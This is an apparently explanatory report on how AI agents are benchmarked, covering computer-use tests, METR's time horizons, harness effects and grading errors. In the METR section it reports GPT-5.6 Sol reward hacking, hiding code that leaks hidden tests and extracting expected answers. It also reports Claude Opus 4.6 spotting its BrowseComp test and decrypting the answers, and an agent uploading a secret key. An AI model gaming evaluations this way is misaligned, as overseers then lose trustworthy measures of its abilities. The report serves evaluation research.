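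A model can also get a full score while doing damage. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a code-sharing site. It saw a secret access key in one of the files, treated it as part of the program, and uploaded it with everything else. The main score was 1.0, and only a separate safety check caught the leak.

### Which steps go wrong

Checking only the final state doesn't show whether an agent failed immediately or at the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored progress along the way as well as the final result. It divided 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. Annotators then reviewed recorded attempts step by step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task.

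GPT-5.6 Sol took over the judging for the main results. It agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It rated four other models above itself, which eases the worry that it favoured its own work. The completion figures exclude subgoals that turned out to be impossible, for example because a menu option did not exist.

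| Model (highest effort) | Tasks with every subgoal done | Clicks that made progress | Drags that made progress | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
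| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

The first four models are within three points of one another, or about nine tasks, which is too close to rank them. They differ much more in how they work. Sonnet 5 was nearly as likely as Opus 4.8 to finish a task, but fewer than half of its drags were useful, and it spent about 40 steps on each impossible subgoal before moving on. GPT-5.6 Sol took the most direct route when it succeeded. MiniMax M3, an open model, often failed at basic actions, such as clicking the button that closes a window.

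Even strong agents sometimes took steps unrelated to the goal. Claude Opus 5 took 59 such steps in one attempt, yet still completed every subgoal. A test of the final state would give that attempt full marks, although the user would have paid for the unnecessary steps and waited for them.

The tasks also covered unfamiliar versions of Linux and its desktop. Sonnet 5 completed 82.1% of the tasks with less common applications, but only 60.8% of those on unfamiliar systems. Most open models had larger drops, and the small model Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 20.5% to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies have little commercial reason to train models on rarely used systems.

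### Phones, Macs and Windows

Testing agents on other operating systems matters because most office workers don't use Linux. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested agents on six platforms with 48 tasks each, plus 12 tasks that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. To avoid using real accounts, they built 18 imitation applications for things like banking, shopping and travel booking, and 180 of the 300 tasks use them. For the human baseline, people with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks needed about 68 steps and just over three minutes per task.

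The frontier models did better than people on Linux and far worse on Apple's systems.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
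| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the seven rows | 77.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 58.6% |

Opus 5.5 has the highest average, but its lead depends on giving the 12 combined tasks as much weight as the 48 tasks on each platform. Astra solved 201 of the 300 tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 200, so they are effectively tied.

The contrast between platforms is harder to dismiss, because human scores vary by only about 11 points across the table, while Gemini 4 Argon's vary by 77. The researchers adjusted the tasks to take people a similar number of steps on each system, so the iOS tasks shouldn't be much harder in themselves. OSWorld and many later tests run on Linux, and developers may have trained their models mostly on similar machines. If so, a score of 86% on OSWorld overstates how well the same model would use an iPhone or a Mac.

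The agents made four common types of error. They clicked a neighbouring control or misread a crowded screen. They lost track of copied information or forgot one of the places where a result had to go. They left work that looked finished on the screen but had not been saved in the right form. They acted before a program had loaded or missed a confirmation box. In the banking application, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel application, an agent's five confirmed bookings looked right, but the check found one duplicate and one omission.

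The harness may have caused some of the memory errors. By default, each agent received only the current screenshot and its three most recent steps, on tasks that allowed at least 300 steps. An agent with better notes or a longer history might have remembered that it had already sent the money. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

### Speed

An agent that finishes a task correctly may still be too slow to be worth using. *OSWorld-Human* (Reyna Abhyankar, Qi Qi and Yiying Zhang, 2025) added a human solution to each OSWorld task to compare agents with people. Agents at the time could take tens of minutes on work that took people a few minutes. Most of the delay came from the model's planning and its reviews of its own progress. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as those at the start.

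Since then agents have become much faster. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed many models on identical virtual machines, from the instruction to the agent's last action. It used 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0, chosen so that models would score much as they do on the larger sets. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% on the OSWorld tasks, including partial credit, and took about 90 seconds per task. Shen and colleagues put the human time on OSWorld at about 112 seconds, so the fastest strong agents now seem roughly as quick as people on short tasks.

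Models with similar scores can differ greatly in speed and cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort scored 91.6% and took 127 seconds, the same as Astra at its "xhigh" setting, but cost $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for Astra. The open model Kimi K3 matched Astra's score at high effort but took 4.4 times as long.

On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Astra at high effort scored 75.0%, took about 15 minutes per task and cost $7.39. At "xhigh" effort it scored less than two points higher and took about 21 minutes. The median task would take a skilled person over an hour and a half, so the agent is much faster on long tasks, though someone has to find and fix its mistakes.

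Of the 90 seconds Astra spent on a short task, the virtual machine running the desktop took about 13 to carry out actions and return screenshots. The rest went to the model's work and to pauses it requested. Astra averaged about six groups of actions per task, or roughly one every 15 seconds.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried several ways to save time, with mixed results:

- When they limited Astra to one action at a time at "xhigh" effort, its score stayed at 91.6% but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.
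- A faster connection cut the virtual machine's share of the time from about 13 seconds to a third of a second, yet the average task took 99 seconds instead of 90. Screenshots now arrived before programs had reacted. In one case Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a picture without it, and asked for another 5.8 seconds later.
- Less reasoning sometimes made an agent slower. At low effort, the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%. At medium effort it took 268 seconds and scored 57.6%, because it wasted fewer steps on actions that did not work.

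OpenAI estimated that the time per task fell from about 75 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol to 40 with GPT-6 Astra, but this estimate comes from a simulation on a different set of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so it is not comparable with the other times given here. Some of the improvement may also come from an update to the Codex harness rather than the model. OpenAI says that Astra and the update together make computer use 1.9 times as fast as with Sol, which is almost exactly the ratio of 75 to 40.

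## Software tasks and the length of work agents can finish

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* timed agents, whereas METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Its best-known figure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Within a year METR's estimates had passed 12 hours, and it was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

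A horizon of 12 hours means that a model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can work alone for that long. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person, partly because it can often write a program in one go.

### From stopwatch to curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which goes roughly like this:

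1. Collect tasks that are self-contained and that a program can mark. The current set, version 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They have about five years' experience on average.
3. Take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours, whereas an ordinary average would give five. If nobody has a successful time, a researcher estimates the length.
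4. Run the model on every task six to eight times and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
5. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. With logarithms to base 2, it is

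*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*β*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. METR fits *h* and *β* to the model's passes and fails, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

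The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative slope *β* of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success in this example |
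|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also large for real models. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the longest horizon on version 1.1.

A 50% success rate at a given length is also an average over many tasks, and a model's success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at the model's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gave it the same kind of job every week might therefore have seen it succeed every time or fail every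 time, depending on the job.

### From one hour to at least sixteen

METR's estimates have risen steeply since early 2025, with wide margins of error. The first five rows come from the January 2026 release of version 1.1.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
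| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |

Opus 4.6 has more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap a great deal. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Which of two models has the longer horizon is somewhat more certain than the intervals suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks shifts both estimates in the same direction.

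Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the error inflated the newest models' horizons most. Correcting it lowered their horizons by up to 20% and left Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The first five rows of the table predate the correction, so the horizons in the later ones among them are probably a little high.

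The estimated rate of growth depends on the starting date. In its January release, METR estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17, so projections a few years ahead depend heavily on which rate is used.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the older set of 170 tasks, compared with 131 days on the new set. Moving to the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one early version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

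### Why the scale stops at about 16 hours

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model usually passes and others that it usually fails. The best models now pass so many of the long tasks that few are left that they usually fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

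When a test has few long tasks, a model's results on very short tasks can shift its estimated time horizon. METR tested this by taking Opus 4.6's record and changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which leads it to overestimate success on long tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

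A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did extremely well on RE-Bench, and without the published tasks its horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and not the result of leaked answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at making programs faster or more accurate.

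The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

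Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. Very long tasks that a program can mark would therefore resemble real work even less than the current tasks do.

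### When the model cheats

The 11.3-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR treats reward hacking, which it calls cheating. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

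METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

The lowest figure could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. But the highest figure includes work the model never did. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best models of the time. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could get a different rate from the same model.

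### What the hours mean outside the test

METR says its human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. An employee who has worked on a program for years might take 20 minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer two hours. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In work published by METR (2026), the same procedure gave similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for vision-based computer use. The estimated horizon for making coffee with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Agents have since improved at using screens, but they still complete fewer than half of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

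Critics object to both the tasks and the 50% success threshold. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task, that none involves working with other people or agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Witkin also thinks the people METR timed are too few and too unrepresentative to support the conclusions readers draw from the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% success is a low bar for software people have to rely on, and that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

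Marcus is right about reliability, and METR makes a version of the same point, noting that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. But METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%, and its measured horizon would be zero.

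Witkin's objections are strongest against a literal reading of the hours. They are weaker against the trend, since the models in the series faced much the same tasks, and those tasks range from seconds to more than 20 hours. An error of a factor of two in the human times matters little over that range. However, the METR author concedes that because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, a consistent error in those estimates could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

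Records from real work suggest that the literal reading overstates how often agents succeed. On the illustrative curve above, a model would succeed on about 81% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October.

### Harder questions for newer models

METR has relied less on a single number for the models released since the summer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. In one, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model within a budget. Another tests its reasoning on a collection of rated philosophical and conceptual arguments.

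In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its time-horizon plot, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

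Models are also improving at tasks that require judgment. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models still do worse on judgment tasks than on coding, possibly because reinforcement learning relies on quick checks, and nobody can check a new research direction as quickly as a program can test code.

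METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% cut took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500.

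Six models then started from a recent record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. These figures are uncertain because the human cost is based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a contest where the easy improvements have already been made is a useful complement to tasks with a known solution.

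### Coding tests and a long attack

Coding benchmarks are a more direct way to compare the newest models, though their scores don't translate into hours. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and uses programs to check the results. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would merge a change, which is a stricter standard because a change can pass every test and still be hard to read or break the project's conventions. In follow-up work, METR similarly found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

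Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and also calculates separate versions by subject. Its analyst Jaeho Lee compared September's models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Some forecasters use the overall index to estimate horizons that METR's older tasks can't measure. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, Astra's horizon would be about a third longer than Fable 5.1's, a difference far smaller than METR's margins of error. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. His estimate extrapolates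 beyond the longest task in version 1.1, so it is much weaker evidence than the measured series.

Long attacks on simulated computer networks also test endurance, because each step depends on earlier ones. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, in every run they completed. This is strong evidence that the models can sustain a long chain of dependent actions, at least when they can try again after a dead end. However, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the exercise had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

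## Audits of the tests

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Scores can mislead even without cheating. The grading program may make mistakes, the task may not require the skill it is meant to test, or part of the score may come from the harness. The test material may have been in the model's training data, or the model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers have measured these faults by rereading recorded attempts, checking tasks one at a time, swapping harnesses and writing new questions. Some faults raise scores and others lower them.

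### Marking errors

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked whether agents had really failed in 150 public recordings that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently judged every recording using the agent's written reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the recordings, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

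Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was impossible as written.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work marked wrong | Broken tasks | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
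| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One WebArena agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker compared its answer with a fixed text and failed it. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine, and another showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated visitors. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

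The rates for single benchmarks are rough because the samples are small. People and models also disagreed about what counts as a failure. On the 104 recordings that everyone judged, one judge called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and another 20.2%. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of wrongly rejected work instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

These errors lower scores, probably most for strong agents. Suppose a checker rejects correct work on 5 tasks out of 100. An agent that can do half of all the tasks loses about 2.5 points, which is about a twentieth of its recorded failures. An agent that can do 95% of them loses almost 5 points, or about half of its recorded failures. Dong and colleagues audited older recordings, so the share of wrong verdicts may well be higher for the agents that now score around 90% on OSWorld.

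Checkers can also pass bad work, which raises scores. Epoch AI found an example when it reviewed OSWorld. In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet starts at 260%, and the checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. Nobody seems to know how common such passes are. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, and they say successes still need to be audited.

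Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks had serious errors, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some checkers were too lax and others too strict. One task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its checker also requires pickup and return at noon. Another has a wrong answer key, which gives 24.93 where Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Because such errors can raise or lower scores, the 10% figure can't be used to correct a system's score. But the best systems now fail only about a tenth of the tasks, so faulty tasks could account for a large share of those failures, unless the developers have since fixed them.

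The main remedy is to test the checker as well as the agent. Dong and colleagues recommend trying the checker on unusual but valid solutions and on work that should fail, rerunning a sample of tasks before release, and publishing recordings with screenshots so that outsiders can dispute a verdict. XLANG Lab did some of this before releasing OSWorld 2.0.

The recordings also show how agents failed, which a pass or fail mark leaves out. Of the 122 genuine failures, 36 came from an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Only 17 failures came from clicking the wrong thing, losing earlier information or misusing a tool. A simple program could flag many of the repeated actions without running a model, though it would have to ignore pages that are merely slow to load.

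### Desktop tasks that need no desktop

In its review, Epoch AI also examined what OSWorld's tasks require. One author sorted 361 tasks (all but eight that need Google Drive), and the other checked a random sample.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal (a command-line window). In one, the user wants to force a frozen word processor to close from the command line. This is a fair test of using a computer, but it doesn't require the agent to find buttons on the screen.

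About another 30% of the tasks were meant to be done through the screen, but the agent can replace much of the clicking with a short program. One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would drag and paste, but an agent can look at the screen once to see which file is open and then change the file with a few lines of Python. Agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the screen. Claude Sonnet 4 installed spreadsheet software for Python during a task when its harness gave it no such tool.

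Nearly half the tasks therefore measure programming to some degree, so anyone who treats the score as a measure of mouse and keyboard skill will overestimate that skill. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who just wants the cells filled. Leaderboards now partly separate the two abilities by listing agents that work from screenshots alone, though these agents can still type commands into a terminal window.

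Another 10% of the tasks depend on live web pages. In a TripAdvisor search for the cheapest hotel in New York, the checker looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Such changes lower scores by a different amount each month. OSWorld 2.0 avoids the problem by using imitation websites. For tests meant to measure searching the live web, Dong and colleagues suggest putting a date on each task and its answer.

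The tasks have changed as well. XLANG Lab rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025, and by the time of Epoch AI's review it had changed another 10%. Each repair makes the test fairer, but it also makes newer models look better compared with older ones that took the faulty version. The rise from 12% to around 90% is far too large for repairs to explain, but they may fully account for a difference of a few points between models tested months apart.

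Some tasks mostly test whether the agent guesses what the user meant. In one, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes form a single group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the request was clear enough to be fair. People completed 72% of the original tasks, which suggests unclear instructions spoil at most 28%.

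### One model, three harnesses

ARC Prize publishes two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness changes the result so much. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest measurement of this effect for computer use. It starts from 169 tasks for 25 Mac applications, some adapted from an earlier benchmark and the rest new. Each has four variants, with the request reworded and details such as file names and dates changed, for a total of 676 tasks. Nearly 60% involve both the screen and the command line. Every attempt starts on a fresh virtual Mac and ends after at most 50 steps, and scripts check the result.

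Fu and colleagues ran eight general models in three harnesses. The simplest gives the model screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several cooperating agents. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, runs on the Mac itself and adds a command line, AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling applications) and a library of "skills", ready-made instructions for particular jobs. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved on a single attempt.

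| Model | Screen control only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.6% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 14.5% | 28.6% | 26.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.7% | 9.6% | 0% |

Which of the leading models comes first depends on the harness. In the plain harness, which allows only screen control, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 19 points, but in OpenClaw it lost by 13. GPT-5.4 barely benefited from a richer harness, while Claude's score nearly doubled. On the 140 tasks that use several applications, GPT-5.4 did best in the plain harness (48.6%, against 45.0% in OpenClaw), while Claude rose from 20.7% to 63.6%. The two InternVL models scored zero in OpenClaw because they could not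 write tool calls in the form it requires. For much the same reason, eight other models trained specifically to operate screens ran only in the plain harness, where the best solved 18.8% of tasks.

Claude also took fewer steps in OpenClaw, averaging fewer than 9 per task compared with 27 with screen control, though the cost rose from $0.98 to $1.35. The 50-step limit may have prevented some successes in the plain harness.

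To find out where OpenClaw's advantage comes from, Fu and colleagues compared tasks that its recipes cover with tasks that they don't.

| Model | Recipe: screen only | Recipe: AgentS3 | Recipe: OpenClaw | No recipe: screen only | No recipe: AgentS3 | No recipe: OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |
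| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% | 13.8% | 37.5% | 43.1% |

They conclude that OpenClaw's lead comes mainly from its recipes. This is right for GPT-5.4, which scores 10 points higher with OpenClaw than with screen control on tasks that have a recipe and 12 points lower on tasks that don't. Recipes also explain why Claude does slightly better overall in OpenClaw than in AgentS3, since it does better in AgentS3 on tasks without them.

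The recipes do not explain Claude's gain over screen control, which is about 34 points on tasks with a recipe and 29 on tasks without one. Gemini shows the same pattern. For these two models, most of the benefit probably comes from working directly with files and applications instead of through the screen. Fu and colleagues also point out that OpenClaw did worse than screen control for five of the eight models on tasks without recipes, but two of those five are the InternVL models, which failed every task in OpenClaw. The tasks with recipes were easier anyway, since even the plain harness, which has no recipes, did far better on them than on the rest.

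The models also differed in consistency. In OpenClaw, Claude solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries and GPT-5.4 solved 82.8%, but Claude solved 58.6% all four times and GPT-5.4 only 38.5%. Fu and colleagues call these four attempts, but every percentage matches a whole number out of 169, so the attempts seem to be the four variants of each task and not exact repeats.

When a score is read as a measure of the model's own ability, a rich harness inflates it and a badly matched one deflates it. To address this, Fu and colleagues leave the choice of harness open and report results for several. Dong and colleagues ask benchmark authors to fix and publish the operating system, application versions and harness software so that scores can be compared.

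### Old security flaws and new ones

When a software flaw becomes public, explanations and sometimes working attacks soon appear online, so tests built on known flaws are prone to contamination. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% on the original to 5.5%.

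The 61-point drop is an upper bound on how much familiarity raised Astra's score, and the true effect could be much smaller. On the new version, an agent succeeds only if it can run code of its own choosing on the target. OpenAI's announcement includes no such rule for the older test, which may have been more lenient. Some of the new flaws may not allow such an attack, which would make a score of 100% impossible. The new version also stopped each attempt after 300 turns. OpenAI says this limit made Sol's score misleadingly low, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

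Astra is clearly not relying only on memory, since it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. On the newer version, Astra's score is more than three times Sol's, even on the more generous figure. The older test hid this difference because Astra reached the maximum score. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 has now "essentially saturated" the older test too.

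Answers can also leak while a model is taking the test. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure information on the web, and its answers have spread to academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where an agent can come across them through ordinary searches. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

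Both kinds of leak raise scores. Test-makers respond by using recent material, as OpenAI did, or by keeping questions private, as Epoch AI and ARC Prize do. They can also block access to the open web for tasks that don't need it. Anthropic's article includes a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find a page and remove it from their training data.

### When a model notices the test

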